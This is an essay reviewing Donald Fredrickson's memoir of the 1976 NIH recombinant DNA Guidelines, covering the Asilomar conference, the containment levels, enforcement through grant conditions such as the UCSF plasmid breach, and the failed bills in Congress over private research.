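# Donald Fredrickson's memoir of the NIH recombinant DNA Guidelines

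## The memoir, its author and what Asilomar left to the NIH

*The Recombinant DNA Controversy* (2001) is a memoir by Donald Fredrickson, the physician who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from July 1975 to 1981. The NIH is the main US funder of biomedical research and is not a regulatory agency, but in 1976 it issued safety rules, the NIH Guidelines, for research with recombinant DNA (rDNA), which is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different sources. The rules originated in 1974, when a small group of molecular biologists called on colleagues everywhere to join them in putting off certain experiments. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar, California, set the terms for resuming them. The memoir describes how those terms became conditions of NIH grants, how Congress nearly replaced them with a law, and how the NIH relaxed them.

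### A director's account

Fredrickson did not attend the Asilomar conference and first saw the site in February 2000, at a 25th-anniversary gathering, when he had just finished the book. He had taken over the NIH five months after the conference and, he writes in the preface, "unsuspectingly inherited" the job of guiding the controversy. He estimated that it took at least half his time from 1976 to 1978. His stated purpose is to put in context everything that came after Asilomar, rather than to retell the story of the conference. Most of what officials did in those years had never been described in print, and he wanted their successes and errors on record for the next time that "high science and a powerful government" had to deal with each other.

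The book has thirteen chapters. One covers Asilomar and two cover the rest of 1975. The long middle section covers the 1976 Guidelines, an environmental impact statement, the bills in Congress and the revision of the rules, and chapter 11 covers the winding down from 1979 to 1981. The book ends with two short chapters, "Moral" and "Epilogue". Fredrickson worked from his extensive diaries and from the NIH's archive of hearing records, correspondence and documents, most of which the agency had carefully kept from the beginning.

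Few participants' accounts rest on such full records, and the memoir is strong evidence of what the NIH did, when, and under what pressure. It is also a defence by a man who was answerable both for protecting the public and for getting the research moving again. Fredrickson describes the NIH's task as winning society's acceptance of the technology, and he leaves little doubt that he leaned towards the research. In the preface he complains that the Asilomar rules limited experiments so severely that, paradoxically, they hindered efforts to find out how large the risks were. Ten years earlier, Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, had written that by restricting themselves the scientists jeopardized the freedom their work depended on. His is only one of several accounts to weigh on whether the rules were needed and whether a funding agency should have run them.

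LeRoy Walters, the Georgetown University ethicist who wrote the foreword, is not a very independent judge of the memoir. He served three terms on the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), which drafted and revised the Guidelines for the NIH director, and he ends by expressing "a great debt of gratitude" to Fredrickson. He does acknowledge that Asilomar's invitation list was narrow and the meeting semi-private, that the 1976 Guidelines lacked a clear process for their own revision, and that there are good arguments in theory for separating the oversight of research from its funding. But he thinks the arrangement worked reasonably well and that the whole episode set the research back by two or three years at most.

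In his *New England Journal of Medicine* review, *The Recombinant DNA Controversy*, the molecular biologist Kevin Struhl (2001) found the memoir "meticulously documented, well balanced, and accurate" but hard to read. He found it a mixture of federal document, legal brief and diary, with technical passages that non-scientists could not follow. Fredrickson's opinions on the main questions (who should sit on the committee, whether towns could write stricter rules, how to reach private industry) are scattered through the narrative, and Struhl was disappointed that it gave so little space to the general relation between science and the public.

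Struhl had himself carried out an experiment that the rules nearly banned, and he adds a view from the laboratory that a director's diary could not provide. He recalls that researchers followed the Guidelines grudgingly and thought the precautions excessive and arbitrary. Nobody treated the recombinant DNA itself as a hazard, because that would have meant disinfecting electron microscopes and ultracentrifuges after every use. The two men agree that the book is reliable, but both belonged to the world Fredrickson was defending. Someone who had thought the rules too lax might have judged the book's balance differently.

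### Joining DNA, and what people feared

The technique depends on restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA at particular points. In 1972 a student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated one called EcoRI. Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, then discovered that EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends, short overhangs that cling to any other end cut by the same enzyme, even if the two pieces come from different organisms.

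To copy a joined piece of DNA, a researcher splices it into a carrier, or vector. The vector may be a plasmid (a small ring of DNA found in bacteria) or a bacteriophage (a virus that infects bacteria). The researcher then puts the vector into a bacterium, and the foreign DNA multiplies as the bacterium does. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford first joined two plasmids that each carried resistance to a different antibiotic. Soon afterwards, as Cohen recounts in *The Manipulation of Genes*, he and his colleagues put genes from the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, and then from a toad, into *E. coli*.

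*E. coli* was the natural choice of host, since geneticists had worked for decades with a stable strain called K-12, cultured from a patient at Stanford Hospital in the 1920s. It was also a source of worry because other strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut, where they can swap genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. A gene that a scientist put into the laboratory strain might therefore spread to other bacteria.

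Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned the first experiment to cause alarm. In 1971 he intended to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus, and to put the hybrid into *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and had contaminated polio vaccine. Mertz, who worked with Berg, described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist teaching there, telephoned Berg to object. He advised Berg, roughly, to use a carrier that could not grow in a gut bacterium. Berg asked around and found that others were uneasy too, and that autumn he postponed the *E. coli* step.

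### From a conference vote to a moratorium

Until then, scientists had discussed the matter only among themselves. In the summer of 1973 Boyer told a Gordon Conference, one of a series of informal research meetings in New England, what EcoRI could do, and someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." Two researchers from Cambridge asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, for a discussion of hazards, which took place on the last morning and lasted about half an hour. Those still present voted to send a letter asking the National Academy of Sciences and its Institute of Medicine to set up a study committee. They also agreed to publish the letter, which appeared in *Science* that September.

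The Academy asked Berg to take charge. He met with six other scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974. Berg remembered Norton Zinder saying there that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments. Eleven people signed the published letter, and principle was not the only reason the group had grown from seven. According to one history that Fredrickson cites, Cohen learned that no plasmid specialist had attended the meeting, feared that the restrictions would fall on his own field, and threatened to write a rival letter. Berg invited him to sign, and other Stanford scientists followed.

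In their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to join them in "voluntarily deferring" two kinds of work. One was building plasmids that might carry antibiotic resistance or toxin production into bacteria that lacked them, or that combined resistances not already found together in nature. The other was linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to anything that copies itself, such as a plasmid. They also wanted researchers to weigh carefully any plan to put animal DNA into bacteria, since animal cells often contain sequences shared with tumour viruses. They asked the director of the NIH to consider setting up a committee to oversee experiments on the hazards, develop ways to limit the spread of the molecules and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early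 in 1975. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

The letter bound no one, and its signers proposed no penalties or inspections. Scientists still observed the moratorium universally, although many protested, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. This was remarkable, because researchers had not always kept such commitments. A couple of years earlier, the NIH virologist Andrew Lewis had persuaded the agency to share certain hybrid viruses only with researchers who signed an agreement to take precautions, and Fredrickson notes that a number of the signers failed to live up to it. The moratorium may have been easier to keep because it covered a narrow range of experiments and a meeting was already planned for the end of it. In France, it was not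 purely voluntary. The state research agency used its review of grants in the summer of 1974 to impose a pause like the American one, well before the NIH attached any such condition to its own money.

### What the conference agreed

The NIH was the main funder of the Asilomar conference, which ran for three and a half days, from 24 to 27 February 1975. The *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. The organizers invited people doing or planning the research, and experts who could help judge its hazards. Science for the People, an activist group of scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone and that the moratorium should continue until the public had a say. The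 conference never formally discussed the letter.

The central idea was containment, and the participants distinguished two forms. Physical containment keeps organisms in the laboratory with equipment and procedures such as safety cabinets, filters, restricted access and air pressure that draws air inward. Biological containment uses a host bacterium and a vector chosen or engineered so that they cannot survive or spread outside it. The British-based biologist Sydney Brenner led a session on biological containment on the second day, and a group of phage specialists worked late that night and had designed a safer vector on paper by morning. Biological containment appealed to researchers partly because a weakened host could make up for the lack of an expensive containment room.

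In the published version, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set down the rule that containment "should match, as closely as possible, the estimated risk". They described four levels:

- **Minimal risk:** the habits of a hospital microbiology laboratory, with lab coats, no eating and prompt disinfection.
- **Low risk:** no pipetting by mouth, access for laboratory staff only, and safety cabinets for any step likely to throw up a mist of droplets.
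- **Moderate risk:** gloves, negative air pressure, and hosts and vectors with a clearly impaired ability to multiply outside the laboratory.
- **High risk:** air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste, and rigorously tested hosts and vectors.

(The NIH later labelled its own physical levels P1 to P4 and its biological levels EK1 to EK3.)

Assigning experiments to levels took much guesswork. Experiments with DNA from mammals and birds called for moderate-risk containment and a weakened host, because that DNA seemed more likely to hide viruses dangerous to people. Those with DNA from cold-blooded animals could use low-risk containment with the safest host available, unless the organism made something known to be dangerous. Scientists were to postpone cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture able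 to make a harmful product. Berg and colleagues called the assignments interim. They expected precautions to be strictest at the start and to change as knowledge improved, and they acknowledged that many of the hazards might turn out smaller than people then suspected.

### The vote

On the evening before the last session, a panel of lawyers told the scientists that government would insist on a say in the decision, and explained negligence and strict liability to them. According to Fredrickson, this made the participants more determined to show that they could finish what they had begun. The organizers stayed up drafting a statement, and Berg had until noon the next day to get agreement on it.

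He hoped to avoid formal ballots, but Brenner forced one on the sentence "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." It passed overwhelmingly. Participants then spent the morning disputing which experiments belonged at which containment level. As the lunch bell rang, Berg called for a show of hands on the whole document as a provisional statement. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing its wording. By one count about four people voted against it, though Fredrickson could later name five: Cohen, Joshua Lederberg, James Watson, Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky.

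Two of them had explained their reasons earlier in the week. Lederberg feared that the recommendations would become legislation. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted the moratorium to end without such detailed restrictions. Andrew Lewis dissented in the other direction, arguing in a one-man minority report that experiments with animal virus DNA should wait for safer vectors. His working group moved somewhat towards his position the next day.

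The near-unanimous vote is weaker evidence of conviction than it looks. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut bacteria, thought that hardly anyone there knew how to handle dangerous organisms, and later described the participants as "a bunch of innocents abroad". He still voted yes, and told Fredrickson in 1990 that he had not had time to consider all the issues and so could not be completely negative. The published text also differed from the one the participants voted on, because the organizers redrafted it to include that morning's amendments and written comments that arrived after the meeting.

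Berg and colleagues left one section of the provisional statement out of the published version. It was meant mainly for American institutions, and the conference had not discussed it. They still thought that someone should work out how to monitor compliance, so they attached an outline titled *A Plausible Model for Monitoring Compliance with Containment Guidelines* to their report to the Academy. In the published statement, they only urged individual scientists to use the proposals as a guide until national bodies produced their own codes.

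In the United States that wait was very short. In October 1974 the NIH had set up the committee that the 1974 letter requested, the RAC, which held its first meeting as soon as Asilomar ended. Szybalski, who had just voted no, was a member. The committee advised the NIH to use the conference's recommendations as interim rules for the research it funded, until it could write more specific ones.

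## How Asilomar's recommendations became conditions of NIH grants

The NIH took the advice, and the Asilomar statement served as its interim rulebook for the next sixteen months. Fredrickson was not yet director, and it was DeWitt Stetten, the agency's deputy director for science, who chaired the RAC. Sources disagree about its first meeting. According to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), the members met in San Francisco immediately after the conference. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history for the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, puts the meeting in Bethesda, Maryland, on the day the conference ended. San Francisco is likelier, since the participants only broke up at lunchtime in California. (The date 26 February also turns up, which is a day before the conference closed.)

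### Three drafts and a hearing

In May 1975 the RAC asked a subcommittee under David Hogness, a Stanford biochemist who had signed the 1974 letter, to write a draft. The full committee reworked it at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in July. Many critical letters followed, most calling the rules too lax and the rest too strict, so the committee appointed a second subcommittee, under Elizabeth Kutter, to revise the text. When the members met at La Jolla, California, on 4 and 5 December, they had all three versions laid out side by side, line by line. They voted on each item and often added new material.

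In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson called this "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure". The description is fair, because nobody had measured the risks, and a vote could settle an experiment's level without making the choice any better founded. Stetten went to telephone Fredrickson with the news that the country had its rules, and came back crestfallen. "He wants to have a public hearing on them", he told the others.

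The NIH director had long had the authority to issue guidelines to researchers the agency supported without hearings or public comment. Fredrickson had been in the job for only a few months, and he admits that in the autumn of 1975 he had barely heard of restriction enzymes and could not have explained how a federal guideline differs from a regulation. He wanted a hearing because he expected criticism whatever he did, and thought airing the issues was the only way to lower the tension and prepare a defence. On 9 and 10 February 1976 he put the draft guidelines to his own advisory committee, with extra members from law, ethics, consumer affairs and environmental work. Judge David Bazelon's advice to "let it all hang out, warts and all" stayed with him.

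The historian Susan Wright sorted the dissenters at the hearing into three groups (summarized in Yi 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). One group feared that experiments would multiply before anyone understood the risks. The NIH responded by setting containment high at the start and banning the worst cases, though it conceded that its confidence rested "essentially upon the judgment of scientists". Another group worried about laboratories without government money, and the NIH could only hope that those laboratories would follow the Guidelines voluntarily.

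The third group wanted more public representation and got a hearing but very few votes. In July 1976, only one of the RAC's fourteen members, the public affairs professor Emmette Redford, came from outside science and medicine.

The hearing changed the text a little. Fredrickson sent several of the critics' points back to the RAC, which considered them in April. By his account, the changes mainly added administrative structure and turned some of the draft's "shoulds" into "shalls". Yi concludes that the NIH published largely what its scientific experts had recommended, and nothing in Fredrickson's account contradicts that.

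By then, Fredrickson writes, the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar were losing their influence over scientists, and local critics were threatening to regulate or prohibit the research themselves if no federal standard appeared soon. He therefore issued the Guidelines on 23 June 1976, before completing the environmental impact statement that federal law required. The moratorium had held for the few months before a meeting with a fixed date, but even Fredrickson, who admired what the scientists had done, reports that adherence to the more complicated rules that replaced it was already weakening after little more than a year.

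### Reading off the rules for one experiment

Suppose that a researcher in 1976 wanted to cut up all the DNA of a monkey, join the pieces at random to a plasmid and put them into *E. coli* K-12. Molecular biologists called this a "shotgun" experiment. It ranked as more hazardous than work with a single purified gene, because nobody could know what was in the mixture. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, sets out the levels that such experiments required:

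| Source of the random fragments | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Primates | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Primate embryos or germ-line tissue | P3 with EK2 |
| Other mammals, and birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
| Plants, and simple organisms such as yeast | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

Primates ranked highest because their genes might work in a human body and their tissue might carry viruses that infect people. Embryos ranked lower because they were less likely to carry such viruses.

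P3 required safety cabinets and a laboratory with lower air pressure than the rest of the building. P4 required an isolated facility of the kind Asilomar had described for high risks. For biological containment, EK1 was ordinary K-12 with the usual plasmids or phages. EK2 required a deliberately weakened host or carrier, such as a bacterium made dependent on special nutrients or sensitive to bile salts. Laboratory tests had to show that a gene on the carrier would survive outside special conditions no more than once in a hundred million. For EK3, researchers also had to confirm the result in animals, including humans or other primates.

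The table seems to leave the monkey researcher a choice, but in practice there was none. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for certification, and the NIH had certified only three at EK2. Two used a weakened strain called χ1776 with different plasmids, and the third was a modified phage. The experiment therefore had to go into one of the few P4 facilities. Under the Asilomar statement it would have needed only moderate-risk containment and a weakened host. (In announcing the Guidelines, the NIH (1976) acknowledged that they were stricter than the recommendations they replaced.)

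Once the researcher had isolated a single clone and shown that it carried no harmful genes, they could ask the funding agency for permission to move it down to P2 and EK1. If the starting DNA was at least 99% pure and there was evidence that it was harmless, either the physical or the biological containment requirement dropped by one step.

The Guidelines counted human DNA as primate DNA, so cloning the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory. Herbert Boyer did not want to work in one, so he arranged for chemists to build an artificial gene instead. According to Yi, this allowed him to bypass the Guidelines. It was also consistent with the reasoning behind the rule, because the feared hazard was unknown DNA travelling with the gene, and a synthetic gene carries none.

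Some experiments were off limits at any level of containment. The three kinds that Asilomar had postponed stayed on the list: work with DNA from dangerous pathogens (such as the agents of smallpox, Lassa fever and brucellosis), with toxin genes, and with large cultures that make a harmful product, though the RAC could make exceptions for the last. The Guidelines also ruled out:

- using DNA from the riskier tumour viruses;
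- making plant diseases more virulent or able to attack more species;
- releasing any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment;
- giving microbes a drug resistance that they do not acquire naturally, if that could undermine treatment.

The British rules, which came out at about the same time, did not specifically prohibit any experiment. Fredrickson thought the two sets of rules differed because of legal style, with the Americans writing a long code and the British setting minimum rules and letting the rest develop case by case.

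### How a guideline came to bind

Unlike a guideline, a regulation has the force of law, and an agency must follow set procedures to make one. When the NIH printed its rules in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, it explained that they were not "proposed rulemaking in the technical sense". It cited its general power to support research as its authority. The NIH could not order a university to do anything, but it could set conditions on its grants, and it declared that all work it supported must follow the Guidelines.

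William Gartland, who ran the NIH's new Office of Recombinant DNA Activities, proposed the procedure for grant applicants in a memorandum of 18 June 1976. Applicants had to work out the containment their experiments needed and write it into the application. They also had to attach a certification from their institution's biohazards committee and a Memorandum of Understanding and Agreement. The NIH's own laboratories already used this second document to describe the experiment, the host and carrier, the likely risks, the safety measures and the training of staff.

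The application then went to a study section, the panel of outside scientists that judged its merit. The panel had to make its own assessment of the containment, and Gartland wanted panels to reject proposals so inadequate as to be irresponsible. His office had to clear the award before any money went out. An investigator who wanted to change an approved experiment midway had to ask first. The NIH would write to ask whether projects already under way complied, and any part that did not would have to end.

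Little of this was new. Gartland based the application form's entry on the one for research with human subjects, and Fredrickson (1977), in *Summary Statement*, told a Senate subcommittee that the local DNA committees belonged with the boards the NIH already required for human experiments and animal care. The NIH could turn Asilomar's recommendations into grant conditions fairly quickly because universities already knew how to certify things to it.

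The local committees were weaker than this comparison suggests in one respect, which is that they did not judge whether an investigator had rated the hazard correctly. The study sections and Gartland's office did that. In 1976 the committees inspected and certified equipment and facilities, and advised on containment and training. According to Fredrickson, scientists had wanted this arrangement because they did not want local colleagues second-guessing their experiments and were used to decisions from Bethesda. But it caused delays, and the need for prior approval of every change particularly irked them.

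The original Guidelines bound only research that the NIH supported, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) noted. The legal scholar Doni Bloomfield, in *The Republic of Science Grants*, an early draft from 2025, explains that an institution taking NIH money for genetic research must now apply the Guidelines to all such research on its premises, whoever pays for it. A scientist funded only privately therefore comes under the rules because of a colleague's grant. Bloomfield notes that Congress never told the NIH to take on this role. The agency built it up by using its budget, which was $48 billion in 2024. By 2022, more than 2,700 local biosafety committees had registered with it.

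### Enforcement in practice

The first serious test came within months. In mid-January 1977 the RAC provisionally approved a new plasmid, pBR322, but researchers could not use it until the NIH director had also certified it. News of the approval reached the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) by telephone. Axel Ullrich, a German postdoctoral researcher who had been in the country for six months, apparently thought approval was enough. He used pBR322 to clone the rat insulin gene. A colleague, Peter Seeburg, made the same mistake with the gene for rat growth hormone.

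The mistake was innocent, but the laboratory's conduct afterward is harder to excuse. The laboratory learned on 4 February that pBR322 was not certified. According to Yi, the scientists kept working with the clones anyway and showed that one contained insulin sequences. Ullrich destroyed the clones on 19 March, after the head of his department, William Rutter, talked to Stetten. He then cloned the gene again with a different plasmid, which was certified on 18 April. On 23 May the laboratory's directors announced the result at a press conference without mentioning the first attempt.

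The public learned of the breach on 30 September, when Nicholas Wade reported it in *Science*. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other scientists were already wondering how UCSF had finished so fast when a Harvard group was taking considerably longer over similar experiments. The university and the NIH investigated, and the outcome was "no further action".

That leniency can be defended. Cook-Deegan notes that pBR322 was technically safer than the plasmid that replaced it, the NIH certified pBR322 that July, and nobody was in danger. But a federal judge in a patent case later questioned the findings of both investigations. The ruling was under appeal when Cook-Deegan wrote, but it means the NIH may never have had all the facts.

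Fredrickson's diary for November 1977, which the National Library of Medicine lists as *Excerpt from Fredrickson's diary on a hearing with Adlai Stevenson III*, shows how little the NIH knew about compliance with the Guidelines. It learned only from a telephone call by Wade that UCSF's report had been inadequate. Stetten did not remember until October that he had taken a call about a plasmid in March. Gartland had a staff of one and usually kept no record of telephone calls. Some leaders of the National Academy of Sciences wanted a full NIH inquiry, but Fredrickson asked them not to demand one because he feared it would give senators an excuse for a public inquisition. He thought it untenable to say that no law was needed and then take away offenders' grants. He decided instead to tighten the procedures and deal directly with the heads of universities, and he wrote that "It's vain to place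 all hope in the behavior of scientists."

Funding did stop in another case, although nobody had broken the safety rules. Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School had sat on the RAC and thought the hazards imaginary. Through a freedom-of-information request, an environmental group discovered that the NIH had no signed memorandum on file for his experiments. His grants for recombinant DNA work stayed on hold for five months, until investigators concluded that his laboratory had complied with the Guidelines throughout. The two cases show that the NIH, which cleared grants by checking documents, could act when one was missing but had almost no way to see what people did in the laboratory.

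Cook-Deegan recounts the experiment that led to the heaviest penalties. In July 1980, Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave recombinant DNA without authorization to two people with thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder, one in Israel and the other in Italy. The Guidelines applied abroad because they covered any experiment using molecules made with federal research money. Fredrickson appointed a committee of NIH employees to investigate and imposed the penalties it recommended. NIH ended several of Cline's grants early, and for three years he had to attach the committee's report to any new request for NIH funding. He also resigned as chair of his department.

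The sanction was real and could hurt a researcher. But the Cline case is limited evidence of how the NIH enforced the Guidelines, because Cline had also violated federal regulations on human subjects, which Cook-Deegan considers the much more significant offence. There is no comparable case in which the NIH took grants away from someone only for breaching the laboratory safety rules.

Cook-Deegan counts only these two known violations, at UCSF and by Cline. That record is impressive if complete, but a journalist revealed the UCSF breach and an outside group revealed Thomas's missing paperwork, so the NIH was in a poor position to know whether there were others. Struhl remembered people following the rules grudgingly, while an observer in Boyer's laboratory during the insulin race, quoted by Yi, found that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Both accounts may be accurate, since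 most laboratories were not racing for the first mammalian gene.

### A funder policing its own grantees

Roy Curtiss, himself a member of the RAC, raised the most awkward objection at the hearing. The people writing the rules were also doing the experiments, he said, and might appear to have vested interests in what the rules allowed. The problem went beyond the drafting, because the NIH existed to promote research, the study sections that checked containment consisted of the applicants' peers, and Stetten held several roles. He chaired the RAC, had the final say under Gartland's procedure when an applicant disputed a decision, and was the official Rutter turned to about the uncertified plasmid. No one in this process had the job of being suspicious, even if everyone acted in good faith.

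The events of 1977 fit well with Bloomfield's general view that the NIH has been good at writing rules for research but weak at enforcing them or noticing when scientists have too much autonomy. He would give oversight to an agency more focused on enforcement where errors are hard to spot, academic incentives strongly conflict with the public interest, or a mistake could be disastrous. In 1976, people disagreed about whether a mistake with recombinant DNA could be disastrous.

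In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, Walters gives several reasons why the arrangement worked anyway. The NIH and the RAC met in public and published a huge record of their dealings. Fredrickson supported the committee but left it independent, and in late 1978 he broadened its membership. The staff were dedicated, and most members took the work seriously. The openness mattered because it gave outsiders a record to check. The staff's dedication is a weaker reason, since Gartland's office was by its own admission "desperately understaffed".

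Walters's first reason is the strongest. In the 1970s the federal government paid for most recombinant DNA research, chiefly through the NIH and the National Science Foundation, and researchers knew that ignoring the Guidelines could put their funding at risk. This threat could be effective even if it was rarely used. By January 1977 the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense, NASA and the government's energy research agency had all announced that the Guidelines would apply to their grantees too, so an academic who disliked the NIH's terms had few other places to seek funding.

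## Congress, private laboratories and the comparison with AI companies

The Guidelines were a condition of NIH grants, so they bound only those who took the grants. In 1976 a drug company could have cloned a toxin gene, which the Guidelines prohibited outright, and the NIH could have done nothing about it. Fredrickson did not know how much private work was going on. In March 1977 he was still waiting for two industry associations to survey their members, as he testified in the House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment's *Bills H.R. 4759, H.R. 3191 and H.R. 4232* (1977).

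Maxine Singer described the gap in a talk that month, reprinted in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977). She called the threat of losing research support "a powerful sanction". Some researchers had even destroyed material they had made in keeping with the Asilomar recommendations, because the Guidelines now prohibited it. But Singer, who worked at the NIH, also saw an urgent need to extend the rules to work funded by others, and thought a major sponsor of research was the wrong body to enforce them on that work.

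### Cities and states step in

A city can regulate all research within its limits, whoever pays for it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, began contentious hearings in the summer of 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, the city council later set up a biohazards committee to visit laboratories and review the containment for all proposed experiments. (The same source dates the hearings to 1977, which must be a year late, since Singer was already praising the city review board's report in March 1977.) Ann Arbor, San Diego and New York also held hearings, and the environmental health bureau of New York's attorney general recommended state regulation.

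Cambridge turned out fairly well for the NIH. The city council endorsed the Guidelines, and Singer thought the review board had answered doubts about whether lay people could handle a technical question. Fredrickson worried more about dozens of places doing the same and reaching different answers. In his history of the Guidelines, he called the "Balkanization" of the research one of the most serious threats of the period. Many scientists who did not want a federal law saw one benefit in it, that it could stop towns and states from writing their own.

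### Looking for an existing law

In May 1976, before issuing the Guidelines, Fredrickson urged his superiors at the Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW) to ask the president for a committee to coordinate the federal agencies. The secretary agreed, but the White House did nothing. In July, Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits wrote to President Ford asking him to extend the Guidelines to all federal and private research. Ford sent letters in September, and the Federal Interagency Committee on Recombinant DNA Research first met on 4 November, with Fredrickson as chair.

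The committee dealt with federally funded research quickly, and all the research agencies had endorsed the Guidelines by the end of its second meeting, on 23 November. Private research was harder, because the committee needed an existing law that gave some agency power over it. A subcommittee of regulatory agencies and their lawyers examined the statutes on workplace safety, toxic substances and the transport of hazardous materials, as well as section 361 of the Public Health Service Act, which lets the secretary of HEW make regulations to stop communicable diseases from spreading. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaigning group, had already petitioned HEW to use section 361.

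The lawyers concluded that these statutes could impose some of the requirements on much of the research. But no statute or combination of statutes clearly covered all of it, and opponents of a broad reading would probably challenge it in court. An executive order could not cover the rest, because the president would have needed a statute to base it on.

The full committee therefore asked for a new law and, on 15 March 1977, sent a list of suggested elements to Joseph Califano, the new secretary of HEW. It wanted HEW to license facilities and register projects. The law would cover the "production or use" of recombinant DNA, so that nobody could avoid it by disputing whether a pilot plant counted as research. Companies would have to disclose safety information but would get some protection for trade secrets. A single national standard would override state and local laws. Califano acknowledged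 that this would be "an unusual regulation of activities affecting basic science", but thought the potential hazards justified it.

### From the Bumpers bill to Kennedy's

By February 1977, Senator Dale Bumpers of Arkansas had already introduced S. 621, and Representative Richard Ottinger of New York a companion bill in the House. They were the first of twelve bills on recombinant DNA in the 95th Congress (1977–78). On 23 February the NIH invited leading scientists to read passages of the proposed legislation, including its heavy penalties. Fredrickson recalled that the scientists' remaining indifference disappeared two weeks later, after an acrimonious public forum at the National Academy of Sciences.

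Kennedy introduced the administration's own bill, S. 1217, on 1 April. Its text is in the *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements*, which Latker, HEW's patent counsel, sent to universities. The bill would have made it illegal to produce or possess recombinant DNA except in a licensed facility, as part of a registered project and in line with federal standards. The first standards would have been the NIH Guidelines, with any changes HEW thought necessary. The bill would also have let inspectors enter laboratories and seize hazardous material, and barred employers from dismissing staff who reported violations.

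The administration had departed from its own committee on one point. Its bill overrode state and local rules unless they were at least as strict as the federal ones. A *Washington Post* article that Latker enclosed argued that this almost invited towns to add their own regulations, which might be so strict that researchers would move away or, at worst, go underground. The article said it was remarkable that the government would give towns so much freedom over DNA but no say over the amount of meat in a package of bacon. A letter to Kennedy from the genetics department at Stanford University Medical Center (1977) also objected that reopening the debate in every locality would leave the question of reasonable standards unsettled.

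Kennedy thought the bill gave the public too little say. When he introduced it, he asked whether HEW should have a commission made up mostly of people from outside biomedical research, why recombinant DNA research should be exempt from environmental impact requirements, and whether the public had a right to know who was doing the research and where. Fredrickson writes that Kennedy then revised the bill radically and that scientists reacted intensely to the revision. The Senate committee reported out the revised bill on 22 July.

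In the House, Paul Rogers of Florida and his colleagues introduced H.R. 7897 in June. It relied partly on local biohazards committees and allowed a state or town to keep a rule only if it was stricter than the federal one and necessary to protect health or the environment. Early in 1978 Rogers and Harley Staggers tried again with a much simpler interim bill, H.R. 11192. *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a memorandum Burke Zimmerman wrote for Rogers's subcommittee, set out the bill's terms. The table compares them with the Guidelines and with S. 1217 before Kennedy rewrote it.

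| | NIH Guidelines, 1976 | S. 1217 as introduced, 1977 | Interim bill, 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Researchers with NIH support | Anyone producing or possessing rDNA | Anyone carrying out rDNA activities |
| Who is in charge | NIH | HEW, through licences and registration | HEW, which may leave most inspection to local committees |
| Penalties | Loss of funding | Up to $5,000 for each day of a violation; a fine or prison if it is wilful | Suspension of HEW grants, a $5,000 fine or a court injunction |
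| State and local rules | Unaffected | Overridden unless HEW exempts them as equally strict or stricter | Overridden unless stricter and necessary for health or the environment |
| Duration | No end date | Five years | Two years |

Even the simplest bill could not apply the Guidelines to everyone as written. Zimmerman pointed out that their section on roles and responsibilities depended on the NIH's process for reviewing grants, so it made no sense for a company that had never applied for one. The interim bill therefore adopted only the containment levels and the rules on experiments. It also gave HEW new powers of inspection and enforcement, including a $5,000 fine meant for laboratories that had no grants to lose.

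### Why none of them passed

S. 1217 and H.R. 11192 both got through committee, but neither reached the floor. Zimmerman blamed the 1977 failures on too much administrative detail, which gave everyone something to argue about. Amendments on minor points of procedure slowed the bills until they stopped, perhaps "through sheer inertia". He thought the most vocal scientists had misunderstood administrative law and taken federal involvement to mean repression. As a congressional aide promoting the next bill, he had reason to play down principled opposition, but he was probably right that the dispute was never about the content of the safety rules, since nearly every proposal would have used the NIH's.

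Preemption was a more serious obstacle. University administrations lobbied hard for a law that would override local rules, and environmental and public interest groups lobbied just as hard against it. A sponsor who satisfied one side lost the other's support. Both sides could accept having no law, because the universities already had the Guidelines and the environmental groups could still go to city councils.

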